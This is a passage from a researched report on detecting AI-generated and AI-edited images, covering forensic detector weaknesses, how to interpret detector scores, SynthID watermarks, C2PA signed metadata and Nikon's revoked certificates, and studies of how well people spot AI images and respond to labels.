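Some localisation tools also seem biased towards conspicuous objects. In one example, a model had redrawn a rectangle in the background of a tennis picture, but a version of TruFor that researchers had retrained on altered objects marked the player's racket, which nobody had targeted. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) tested for this kind of weakness by giving four editing models two instructions for each photograph, one for a plausible change and one for a change that clashed with the scene. For every type of clash in the benchmark, localisation was worse on the plausible changes. This is a serious weakness because a forger will normally choose a plausible change.

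Edits that people have used to deceive others are harder to collect because researchers also need the original photograph. Yu and colleagues found 20 such edits with their originals. In one, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. A detector passed the test if it accepted the original and flagged the edit. None of the 24 detectors and models passed on the shopfront pair, and most of them accepted both pictures in 17 of the 20 pairs. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise error rate, but they include the kind of edit that matters most, a small change that reverses what the photograph proves.

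### Do detectors react to the edit or to the whole file?

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors recognise AI-generated content itself. They used 30,000 photographs in which AI models had replaced part of the scene. They made a second version of each by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. The AI-generated content is identical in both versions, so a detector that recognises it should flag both.

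| Detector | Edits caught in the AI model's own output | Edits caught after restoring the original surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Hive (commercial) | 83% | 10% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 86% | 12% |
| Corvi2023 | 89% | 11% |
| DDA | 98% | 20% |
| B-Free | 98% | 65% |

The commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 1 percent or fewer of the untouched photographs in this collection. B-Free stands out in the table mainly because it did well on large edits. When the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture, as it did in about three quarters of the collection, B-Free's accuracy after the restoration was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance.

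The researchers then varied the parts of the picture separately to find out what Corvi2023 was reacting to. It flagged 1 percent of untouched photographs, but 91 percent when they compressed and decoded photographs with a generator's autoencoder without editing them. In edited pictures, it flagged 88 or 89 percent whether the edited region contained AI content or the original scene, as long as the decoder had processed the surroundings.

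Hive and Sightengine showed the same pattern. Hive was right 87 percent of the time when given only the unedited background, and 60 percent of the time when given only the AI-generated part. Sightengine's figures were 89 and 65 percent.

The explanation lies in what the autoencoder discards. It stores the main content of a photograph in far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, which leaves little room for random sensor noise. Nebioglu and colleagues express this with a standard identity for the variation in an image *x* and its compressed version *z*:

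Var(*x*) = Var(E[*x* | *z*]) + E[Var(*x* | *z*)]

The first term on the right is the variation that the decoder can reproduce from *z*. The second is the variation that *z* doesn't determine, which is mostly fine noise. The decoder's best estimate of the missing noise is its average, which is smooth, so the whole picture loses fine noise, including the parts that look unchanged.

The experiment used three older editing models and tested the commercial detectors on only 1,000 images of each type. The result still applies to ordinary editing, because widely used programs, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can keep the original pixels outside the edited region. Edits made with such programs lowered the accuracy of Corvi2023 and B-Free almost as much as the experiment's own restoration did. Hive also did poorly on edits in a separate manual test in *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained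 AI-Edited Images?* (2025), catching 55 of 100.

A flag from these detectors therefore often correctly indicates that AI software processed the file. It is much weaker evidence that somebody changed what the image shows, and a clean result is weak evidence that the image wasn't changed in this way.

### Real photographs that AI has processed

The autoencoder result also means that a detector can flag a harmlessly processed photograph as fabricated. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) had already reported that detectors cannot classify such photographs properly and that this weakness can be abused. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can run it through an autoencoder, and investigators who trust a detector may then dismiss the picture as synthetic.

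Neural compression also causes false positives, even though it is meant to leave the scene unchanged. However, these experiments used autoencoders and compression software rather than products such as Lightroom's Denoise. Based on the results, detectors are likely to produce false positives on AI-enhanced photographs, but the experiments didn't measure how often photographers would encounter them.

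Phone photographs are a more common case. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper that Keuper co-wrote, argued that benchmarks rely on outdated photographs and that researchers need to rethink what "real" means now that cameras enhance pictures automatically. To test this concern, von Stryk and Keuper ran their twelve detectors on 9,115 phone photographs from the web. For each detector, they chose the threshold at which the two kinds of error were equally common on a separate test set.

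The results depended heavily on the images used to set the threshold. A detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2 percent of the phone photographs when its threshold was based on images from an older type of generator, and 39 percent when it was based on modern AI images. Across all twelve detectors, thresholds based on modern images produced false positive rates between 17 and 91 percent.

Those rates don't necessarily reflect anything unusual about phones, because a detector that can barely separate modern AI images from photographs will make many errors of both kinds at an equal-error threshold. A stricter threshold would flag fewer photographs, but it would also catch very few AI images. The researchers also identified the photographs by their camera metadata, so a few may have been edited.

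The test does not confirm that AI processing inside phones causes the false alarms. Only two of the twelve detectors flagged photographs from phones with heavy neural processing more often than photographs from phones with none. Four flagged them less often, and the other six showed no clear difference. But the heavily processed photographs came from phones released between 2018 and 2020, and only 212 of the 935,399 images in the full collection came from phones known to date from 2021 or later. The test therefore can't show how detectors perform on pictures from newer phones such as the Galaxy S26 or Pixel 11.

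Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an error. Von Stryk and Keuper treat a photograph as real if it records a physical scene, regardless of how the phone processed it. Yu and colleagues instructed the general-purpose models to count AI enhancement as a positive. A buyer comparing error rates needs to know which definition each test used.

### Retraining and combining detectors

Better training can prevent many of the false alarms these detectors raise on photographs from modern phones. *SSAFE* (2026) tested how training data affects detection, using a benchmark with photographs from recent smartphones. After training on one collection of 50,000 images, the detector correctly accepted only 29.7 percent of the real photographs as real. After training on a carefully chosen set of 10,000, it accepted 98.3 percent, and it caught 94 percent of the pictures from GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI generator,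 and 81 percent of those from another generator, Frames.

In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou (2025) used better design choices to improve the AUROC of several detectors on social media images by an average of 26.87 percent. Commercial detectors also receive updates. *Organic or Diffused* tested a trick from Reddit that fools Hive by laying a faint picture of a white wall over an AI image, and found Hive harder to fool two months later.

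The gains shrink under difficult conditions. After retraining on the images of Gushchin and colleagues, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.985 on clean test images. On the hardest processed images, the best score was 0.752, a clear improvement on 0.550. A detector with that score would still rate a random photograph as more likely to be AI-generated than a random AI image about one time in four.

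Retraining a detector to find partial edits helps mostly with edits by models it was trained on. In *TGIF2*, retraining raised the localisation score of the tool MMFusion on fully regenerated pictures from 0.13 to 0.74, but the training data included edits by every model in the test. A tool retrained only on edits by FLUX.1 scored 0.10 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2.

Nebioglu and colleagues trained a detector on an equal mix of ordinary AI edits and edits with restored surroundings. It classified 89 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 69 percent of those with restored surroundings. Accuracy fell to 59 percent with an editing model that wasn't represented in the training data. Using ten times as much training data raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points. If that trend continued, going from 69 to 90 percent would take more than 500 times as much data, so the researchers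 think detectors need a different design.

Combining detectors can help because they don't all miss the same pictures. In the test by Yu and colleagues, all ten conventional detectors missed 94 of the AI images, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of those. But flagging every picture that either of two detectors flags also combines their false alarms. Only 35 of 80 pairings of a conventional detector with a general-purpose model had higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

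A more careful rule for combining verdicts might do better. Pairing a localisation tool with a whole-image detector would make sense, since they fail on opposite kinds of edit. But no rule can catch an image that every tool misses, and for 96 of the 600 AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors in each of the three families gave the wrong answer.

### How certain a detector's score can make someone

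An editor can use the catch rates and false positive rates from Yu and colleagues to calculate how much a detector's verdict should change their mind. Suppose the editor starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that AI generated or altered a picture.

| Detector | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Chance of AI after a flag | Chance of AI after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
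| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 94% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 1.7% | 91% | 21% |
| B-Free | 36% | 3.1% | 83% | 22% |
| UniGenDet | 45% | 9.6% | 67% | 21% |
| FakeVLM | 67% | 50% | 37% | 22% |

A flag from one of the better detectors is strong evidence for this editor, but on a platform where only 2 percent of images involve AI, more than half of Gemini's flags would be wrong. The absence of a flag is much less informative. Even when Gemini doesn't flag an image, the editor's 30 percent probability that it involves AI falls only by half. FakeVLM catches the most AI images in this table, but its flags are very weak evidence because it also flags half of all photographs.

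The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the editor's picture resembles those in the benchmark. In the phone test, the same detector's false positive rate on the same photographs was 0.2 percent at one threshold and 39 percent at another. Gemini's low rate is based on 10 false positives among 638 photographs, and very few of the AI images were small edits with a known original.

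The score a detector displays cannot replace this calculation. In tests by Gushchin and colleagues, a retrained detector called DMID ranked images from one version of FLUX.1 very well, with an AUROC of about 0.92, but it caught only 35 percent of them at the usual cut-off of 0.5. A score of 0.3 could therefore be more suspicious than it seems.

A flag from a well-tested detector can justify holding a picture back while someone looks for the original file. It can't establish which part of the scene changed or whether the change matters. The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling does not treat forensic detection as mature. A clean result should barely reduce suspicion that an otherwise original photograph contains a small edit. The shopfront picture with its two vehicles removed would have passed nearly all of these checks, but comparing it with the original reveals the edit immediately.

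## Tests of watermarks and signed metadata

To check a watermark or signed metadata, software only has to find and verify a record left by the tool used on the picture, whereas a forensic detector has to infer from traces that AI changed it. Watermarks hold very little information. Signed metadata can hold a detailed history, but anyone can remove it.

### How a watermark gets into a picture

A watermark can be added while a generator forms the picture or afterwards. In the first approach, the maker builds the signal into the generating process, for example into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Some versions do not reduce image quality, but they can make the pictures less varied, and each generator may need its own detector. In the second, separate software slightly changes the pixels of the finished picture. This lowers quality a little, but it works with any generator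 and could also mark a photograph edited with AI.

Google chose the second approach for SynthID, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain. One neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark, and another, the decoder, looks for it. Engineers train the two with randomly distorted pictures, so that the decoder learns to find the mark after cropping or compression. If *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and τ a random distortion, the training has three goals:

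*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))) = marked

*g*(τ(*x*)) = unmarked

visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) ≤ ε

The first goal conflicts with the third, because a stronger signal survives more distortion but is easier to see. Storing more information in the mark makes both goals harder to achieve. Logos, black-and-white pictures and slow colour gradients are especially hard to mark because they offer few places to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues note that a developer can choose not to mark nearly uniform images.

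### Choosing the detection threshold

Suppose a watermark consists of *n* secret bits, each 0 or 1. The decoder reads *n* bits from every picture it receives, and in an unmarked picture each bit should match the secret one only half the time. If the detector accepts up to *e* wrong bits, unmarked pictures pass by chance at this rate:

false positive rate = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *e*)] / 2ⁿ

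C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* bits are wrong. With 16 bits and at most one error allowed, 17 of the 65,536 possible patterns pass, or 0.026 percent.

Now suppose that a website compresses a marked picture, and each bit has a 95 percent chance of surviving.

| Bits in the mark | Errors allowed | Unmarked pictures flagged | Marked pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
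| 16 | 1 | 0.026% | 81% |
| 16 | 2 | 0.21% | 96% |
| 32 | 6 | 0.027% | 99.9% |

Allowing a second wrong bit catches more marked pictures but produces eight times as many false positives. Doubling the length of the mark avoids this trade-off, provided the encoder can hide twice as many bits without anyone noticing.

The formula treats the bits read from an unmarked picture as fair coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues point out that they usually aren't. If the bits read from some kind of photograph each matched the secret bit 60 percent of the time, the false positive rate in the table's first row would rise from 0.026 to 0.33 percent for such photographs. Being able to calculate the false positive rate is one of the theoretical attractions of watermarks, but the calculation is less dependable when a neural network reads the mark.

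Gowal and colleagues recommend measuring the rate instead. Their method gives each picture a score and compares it with the scores of *N* pictures known to be unmarked:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If only four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as a new picture, the new picture has a *p* of 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. A detector that flags every picture with a *p* at or below 0.1 percent will wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand on average. This guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about coin flips, but it holds only if the pictures people submit resemble the 9,999. The developer can also let the detector return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

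### SynthID under everyday changes

Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to other companies. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday change, including rotation, added text and photo filters. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest changes. The table compares SynthID-O with StegaStamp, an older research watermark, and two watermarks from Meta.

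| Changes to the marked picture | SynthID-O | StegaStamp | VideoSeal 1.0 | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| All 30, at random strength | 99.98% | 72% | 89% | 91% |
| All 30, at full strength | 99.72% | 67% | 77% | 83% |
| Loss of quality, at full strength | 99.99% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.4% |
| Changes of shape or position, at full strength | 99.97% | 16% | 52% | 76% |
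| Several changes combined, at full strength | 98.06% | 27% | 31% | 56% |

Loss of quality, the category closest to heavy compression, hardly affected any of the four watermarks. Changes of shape or position, such as cropping and rotation, produced much larger differences between them. A screenshot or repost typically crops, shrinks and recompresses a picture together, so the bottom row is the best guide to what happens online. In that row, SynthID-O went undetected in about one picture in 50 and StegaStamp in nearly three in four, even though StegaStamp was the most visible mark tested.

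Forensic detectors scored far below SynthID's 99.98 percent in the tests by von Stryk and Keuper, and the different test pictures can't account for most of the gap. However, Google was testing its own product, and its staff decided how strong an "everyday" change could be. Independent researchers would need to repeat the test before a court could treat the figure as established.

SynthID-O also carries a 136-bit payload, which can identify the company or model that produced the picture. The decoder reads it separately from the score that shows whether the mark is present. On average, 99.59 percent of the payload's bits survived the random changes. If the errors were spread evenly, only 57 percent of pictures would keep all 136 bits. Errors probably cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, and a developer can add redundant bits to correct them, but detecting the mark is clearly easier than reading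 its payload.

Watermarks have also survived in some cases outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a fabricated picture of Senator Mitch McConnell circulated while his office was dealing with rumours about his health. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, its SynthID watermark was still readable after the picture had been screenshotted and shared across several platforms. The mark in the sharpened frame from Minneapolis also survived. These cases can't establish a survival rate, because a picture that has lost its mark looks the same as one that never had one, so nobody reports the loss.

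### Which companies use SynthID, and what the public detector gets wrong

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023 and for years used it to mark only its own output. By October 2026 SynthID had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to a Google figure in *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), a company-written article distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Google lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). OpenAI matters most for still images because so many people edit photographs in ChatGPT.

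On 7 October 2026 Google opened its watermark detector to everyone. It reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The Australian research centre ADM+S stresses that the tool detects watermarks and can't recognise AI-generated content without one.

Two weeks after the opening, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. But a politician may not know that an assistant's phone or editing program used AI, so a denial doesn't prove that the label was wrong.

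Five images are too few to establish an error rate, but even a low rate would produce many errors across Google's services, which receive over a million verification requests a day according to Voss (2026), *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*. If those services had the 0.1 percent false-positive rate used in the published test, and most of the files were unmarked, they would wrongly flag up to 1,000 files a day.

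The software around a detector can add errors. Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user checked several files in one conversation, Google's chatbot Gemini repeated the first file's result for the later ones. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. Before the fix, a fact-checker who uploaded a genuine photograph after a fake could have received the fake's result.

### What a C2PA record contains

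C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, works more like a notarised logbook. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls each statement about a picture an assertion. Suppose somebody opens a photograph in an editing program that supports the standard, removes an object and saves the file:

1. The program writes assertions about what happened. C2PA requires at least one about actions, so the record must at a minimum state how this version came about. Others can hold the camera model or the exposure settings.
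2. It calculates a hash of the image data and stores that as another assertion. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. This hash ties the record to the picture.
3. It calculates a hash of every assertion and lists them all in a claim, along with the program's name.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the program stores in the file.

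Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and check the signature against the signer's certificate, a digital identity document that contains the matching public key. If a forger changes "object removed" to "noise reduced", that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and correcting the hash makes the signature invalid. The forger could sign the altered claim with another key, but the certificate would then name a different signer.

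Anyone can create a key and certificate and use them to make a mathematically valid signature, so the last check is whether the certificate comes from a recognised source. According to ImgKey, an unofficial guide to the standard, the specification relies on the C2PA Trust List for this decision.

If the user crops the picture in a second program that supports C2PA, that program keeps the old manifest and adds its own, with a new hash and signature. The new manifest lists the earlier version as an ingredient. A photograph that a camera signed and two programs edited therefore carries three manifests, each with its own signer. The reader can compare only the newest hash with the pixels, because the file no longer contains the earlier versions of the image. The reader depends on each program having checked the file it opened for the older steps.

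### After a screenshot or a repost

The hash is meant to fail after any change, which makes the record fragile.

| What happens to the picture | Watermark | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Readable | Valid |
| A program that supports C2PA crops it | Usually readable | Valid, with the crop added |
| Another program crops it | Usually readable | Missing, or the hash no longer matches |
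| A website recompresses it | Usually readable | Missing or mismatched, unless the site signs a new record |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Usually readable | Missing |

"Usually" here refers to a watermark as durable as SynthID. Whether a C2PA record survives depends on the software that handles the file, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads, so a survival percentage is unnecessary for it.

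The standard offers a partial remedy called a soft binding, which links a picture to its record through a watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of how the picture looks). If a screenshot has lost its manifest, software can use the soft binding to look up a stored copy, but only if somebody has kept one in a database that the checker can reach. Fingerprints also produce more false matches as the database grows, according to Gowal and colleagues, because more pictures will look alike.

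OpenAI uses both systems because C2PA metadata supplies detailed context and the SynthID watermark preserves a signal when the metadata is lost, according to the explanation quoted by InfoQ (2026). The EU's code of practice also asks companies to use both kinds of marking. After a screenshot, the watermark can still show that an OpenAI or Google tool was involved, but the list of edits in the metadata is lost.

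### How often removal and forgery succeed

An attacker can always remove a C2PA record, because it is only data attached to a file. Forging a signature without the secret key practically never works, so the attacker has to steal a key or trick a device that holds one into signing.

Success rates for removing watermarks vary too much for a single figure to be useful. They depend on the watermark, how much damage to the image the attacker accepts and, above all, what the attacker has access to. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy once the encoder or decoder is public. For a closed system like Google's, they aim only to make attacks too expensive on a large scale, and they accept that perfect security is impossible. This is consistent with the theoretical result that no watermark can survive every attack that preserves quality. However, in experiments on text by Harel-Canada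 and colleagues, removal failed more often than it succeeded. The detection rates in Google's table cover only everyday changes, so they don't measure resistance to attack.

Researchers have also forged watermarks, including on real photographs. Google's encoder adapts each mark to the picture, which makes the mark harder to transfer to another picture. A company can also keep fingerprints of every image its generator produces and accept a mark only if the picture matches one of them. Storing fingerprints for billions of images is expensive, so Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete them after a time, which would end the extra protection.

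Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion, but added that this doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Camera makers use signing to mark photographs rather than AI pictures. A camera signs each photograph with its own key as it takes it, so that the photographer can prove where the picture came from. Nikon (2025) added such a service to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025.

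Within weeks the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots in one file, could include an unsigned picture and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service and, in a statement quoted by RedShark News, apologised and confirmed an issue without explaining it. Horshack then got a camera to validate an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that his first demonstration had used a photograph of a screenshot, whereas the pug was an exact digital copy of the generated image. A photograph of a screen may at least show glare or a pixel grid.

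Suspending the service only stopped photographers from installing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the checking software looks up whether a certificate is still valid, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the false pictures.

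The hashes and signatures worked correctly throughout, but the camera signed a picture without checking that the data came from its sensor, and no later check could detect that. Revoking every certificate also hurt honest users, because it withdrew support from genuine photographs as well as the pug image. Since a flaw in one camera mode caused these problems, a camera's signature should be treated as strong evidence that still needs to fit the other facts.

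### When the signing camera uses AI

Even a flawless signature shows only that a particular device produced the file and that nobody has changed it since signing. If a phone's neural network cleans and sharpens the picture before the phone signs it, the signature covers the network's output.

A phone might sign its photographs and also use a generative model for long-distance zoom. If someone photographs a distant shop sign and the model invents two letters, the phone will still sign the result. The image will pass every check, and the record will correctly state that the phone took the picture and when, but the lettering will be wrong. A reader who takes "captured with a camera" to mean "recorded by a sensor" will wrongly conclude that those letters were on the shop sign.

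A more useful record would list the processing that ran before signing. The standard allows this, since makers can add their own assertions, but they must choose to include the information and describe it honestly. Signing the raw sensor data as well would be even better, because an expert could then compare the sign in the finished picture with the few pixels the camera measured. However, raw files are large, and phone users rarely keep them.

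This limit matters when a dispute is about a number plate, a face or a logo, but it matters less in most other disputes. A newspaper that receives a signed photograph of a flooded street, for example, mainly wants to know whether somebody generated the flood, and noise reduction inside the phone doesn't affect the answer.

### Denoising or a deleted witness?

If an AI tool adds a watermark whenever it runs, a detector can show that AI created or edited a picture, but not what the AI changed. It will return the same result for a street photograph whether the tool removed noise, enlarged a blurred face or deleted the only witness to an assault.

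SynthID's 136-bit payload could hold a short code naming the type of edit, but Gowal and colleagues describe using it to distinguish models and customers. Some detectors can show where a mark is. Meta's WAM can mark separate areas of a picture, and Voss reports that Google's detector can point to the marked regions of a partly edited image. That would help with the deleted witness if the tool had marked only the patch of wall that replaced them. If it had marked the entire output, the detector would flag the whole picture, as it would after noise reduction. Gowal and colleagues still listed such partial watermarks as future work in 2025.

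Small edits can also escape marking. Google warned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits made with Reimagine, a generative editing feature in Google Photos, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect. Its example was recolouring a small flower in the background, but a more consequential edit, such as changing a digit on a distant number plate, may alter no more pixels.

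Chatbots make matters worse when they interpret the result as well as report it. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes how a Gizmodo reporter used Gemini to generate a golf-course scene with Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini then told him that somebody had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, although the entire picture was generated. The watermark couldn't have shown that only Grimace was added, so the explanation was presumably a guess about which parts looked plausible.

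A C2PA record can describe edits much better. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, lists cropping and adjustments to colour or contrast among the actions a record can include, and developers can define their own. An editing program could write "noise reduced" for the first copy, "enlarged with AI" for the second and "object removed" for the third. It could also include a small preview of the earlier version that would still show the witness. A preview would help much less with the face, because it would be too small for anyone to compare the features.

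The record may not contain this much detail, because the program that edits the image also writes the record, and it can meet the basic requirement by writing only "edited". Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code must record whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, but further detail is optional, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the media standards body IPTC. The enlarged face and the deleted witness could therefore have the same entry.

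Even the most complete edit history doesn't establish how much an edit matters, but an entry such as "object removed" gives an editor a specific question to ask. A watermark alone or a forensic detector's score can't do that. For AI-enhanced photographs, an intact edit history is the most useful evidence short of the original file, but also the most easily lost.

### Models that anyone can run

Both systems depend on the tool adding a mark. Companies that run a generator on their own servers control that step. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained network, and users run it on their own computers. If a separate program adds the watermark afterwards, as SynthID does, the user can leave that program out.

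Developers can instead train the model so that the watermark is part of everything it generates. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research that built watermarks into open-source text models and found that they survived some editing of the text. Similar methods exist for images, and the French company Imatag has released a model that uses one. This stops casual users from skipping the watermark, but a skilled user with a copy of the model can retrain it to remove the watermark. Users can also choose another model. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) notes that many public models add no watermark and that anyone can train an open model for their own purposes.

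The gap affects the value of a missing mark more than that of a present one. If a larger share of AI images carried marks, but most of the newly marked images were holiday snaps and birthday cards, the increase would do little to help an editor check suspicious pictures.

### Honest users and people with a motive

The case for marks is strong when nobody is trying to hide anything, as in most of the incidents with enhanced photographs. The police in Auckland and Westbrook and the reporter in Michigan used ordinary tools and would have had no reason to remove a mark. Westbrook's picture came from ChatGPT in 2025, before OpenAI adopted SynthID. The same edit today should leave both a watermark and a signed record, which a commenter or journalist could check in minutes without waiting for the department to find the original. No other method can check copied and reposted pictures so reliably.

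Critics reply that disinformation comes from people who do have something to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that metadata can't solve the detection problem because bad actors can remove it, and that C2PA was never intended to stop disinformation online. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* adds that the effect depends on how many other companies join. Marks can also be used to deceive. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can point to a real watermark left by a trivial AI edit, just as someone with a forged picture could have pointed to Nikon's signature.

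The critics are right about determined forgers, so a missing mark is not reliable evidence that an image is authentic. A mark that is present is still useful, because people who deceive aren't always careful. Whoever made the false picture of McConnell used a tool that marked it, and the mark exposed the picture. For now, a checker has to query each company's detector separately, so many marks will go unread.

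## How well viewers spot AI images and what labels do to them

Most people who see a picture online judge it by eye in a few seconds, sometimes with a label, and never use a detector. Researchers have tested how well people do this with and without labels, but mostly on wholly AI-generated images, so the results apply only partly to enhanced photographs.

### Judging by eye

The largest test is Microsoft's online game Real or Not. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses a week of play from August 2024, in which about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from 350 photographs and around 700 images that AI had generated or altered. Players were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. About two thirds of the pictures they saw involved AI, so answering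 "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent. Players correctly identified 63 percent of the AI images and about 59 percent of the photographs.

Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes and city views. They misjudged partly altered photographs more than half the time. The researchers made these by having software pick out a random object, describe it and replace it with an AI version of the same thing. Most of each picture still came from a camera and the scene hardly changed, so players who missed the alteration hadn't necessarily missed anything important. The researchers also didn't balance difficulty across the kinds of image, so the comparison between them is rough.

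Only three pictures fooled more than 80 percent of players, and all three were real photographs. The hardest, which only 12.6 percent of players recognised as real, showed American troops in Afghanistan in odd light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Players seem to have associated AI with a polished, studio-like look, which an enhancement tool could easily give to a real photograph.

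Other tests produced very different scores, largely because they used different pictures, so a single figure for human accuracy means little without a description of the pictures tested. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão chose difficult examples, and 165 users got 54 percent right. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76 percent of AI images and 74 percent of photographs, but their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent.

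Viewers haven't always scored lower on images from newer generators. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults judged 85 percent of portraits correctly. The AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Accuracy fell from about 88 percent among people in their twenties to 66 percent among those in their sixties. Participants may have learned over the years what AI images look like, but the task was also easier because the portraits were clean and participants had four practice rounds with feedback. Both generators are well over a year old, and people may do worse with their successors.

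Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to AI models, and GPT-5.6-sol scored 92.8 percent. When Yu and colleagues tested the same model on images that had circulated online, it caught only 41 percent of the AI images. People's score of 85 percent on the portraits may indicate just as poorly how they would do with news pictures.

### Small edits and false memories

Conventional retouching is the closest well-tested comparison for light AI enhancement. *Altered Images*, a review of research on beauty images, describes an experiment with photographs that had been airbrushed, for example to whiten teeth or remove wrinkles. More than half of the participants didn't notice the manipulation, and many who did couldn't identify what had changed. People who believed that manipulation was common were no better at finding it.

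An edit that nobody notices can also affect memory. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), participants who saw AI-edited versions of photographs reported an average of 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 among those who saw unedited ones. Those who saw the edited versions were also more confident in their false memories. In court, a witness who has already seen an edited version may therefore no longer be an independent check on its accuracy.

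### Does training help?

Professional experience with forensics doesn't reliably make people better at spotting AI images, according to research reviewed in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). Training that points out visible flaws can help, but it often makes people more suspicious of all images, including real ones. One earlier programme improved detection of AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points. Written checklists without example pictures produced no significant improvement.

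Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. The analysts judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute session with an expert and then judged 40 more. Half of them saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't explain the result. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent. Unusually, most of the gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points, although the margin of error puts that rise anywhere from less than 1 point to nearly 28. There was no untrained group for comparison, so practice may account for part of the gain. Pavão's users improved little over repeated attempts, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain it.

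The expert taught analysts to look for malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. Lettering gave away the Westbrook drug photograph, so some of this advice also works for enhanced pictures, though it can't help them spot a plausible but wrong jawline.

### What the wording of a label implies

A label can only help people who see it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), the label was a small banner below the picture, and some participants said they had missed it at first.

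A label's wording affects what people infer. MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* reports that people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with the use of AI, but associated "manipulated" alone with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Translation is also a problem because, MIT Sloan notes, Chinese speakers linked "artificial" to human involvement, while the word suggests automation in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

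Wittenberg and colleagues measured how such wording affects belief. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Only some of the posts had a label. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

| What the label conveyed | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
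|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | First | −0.27 |
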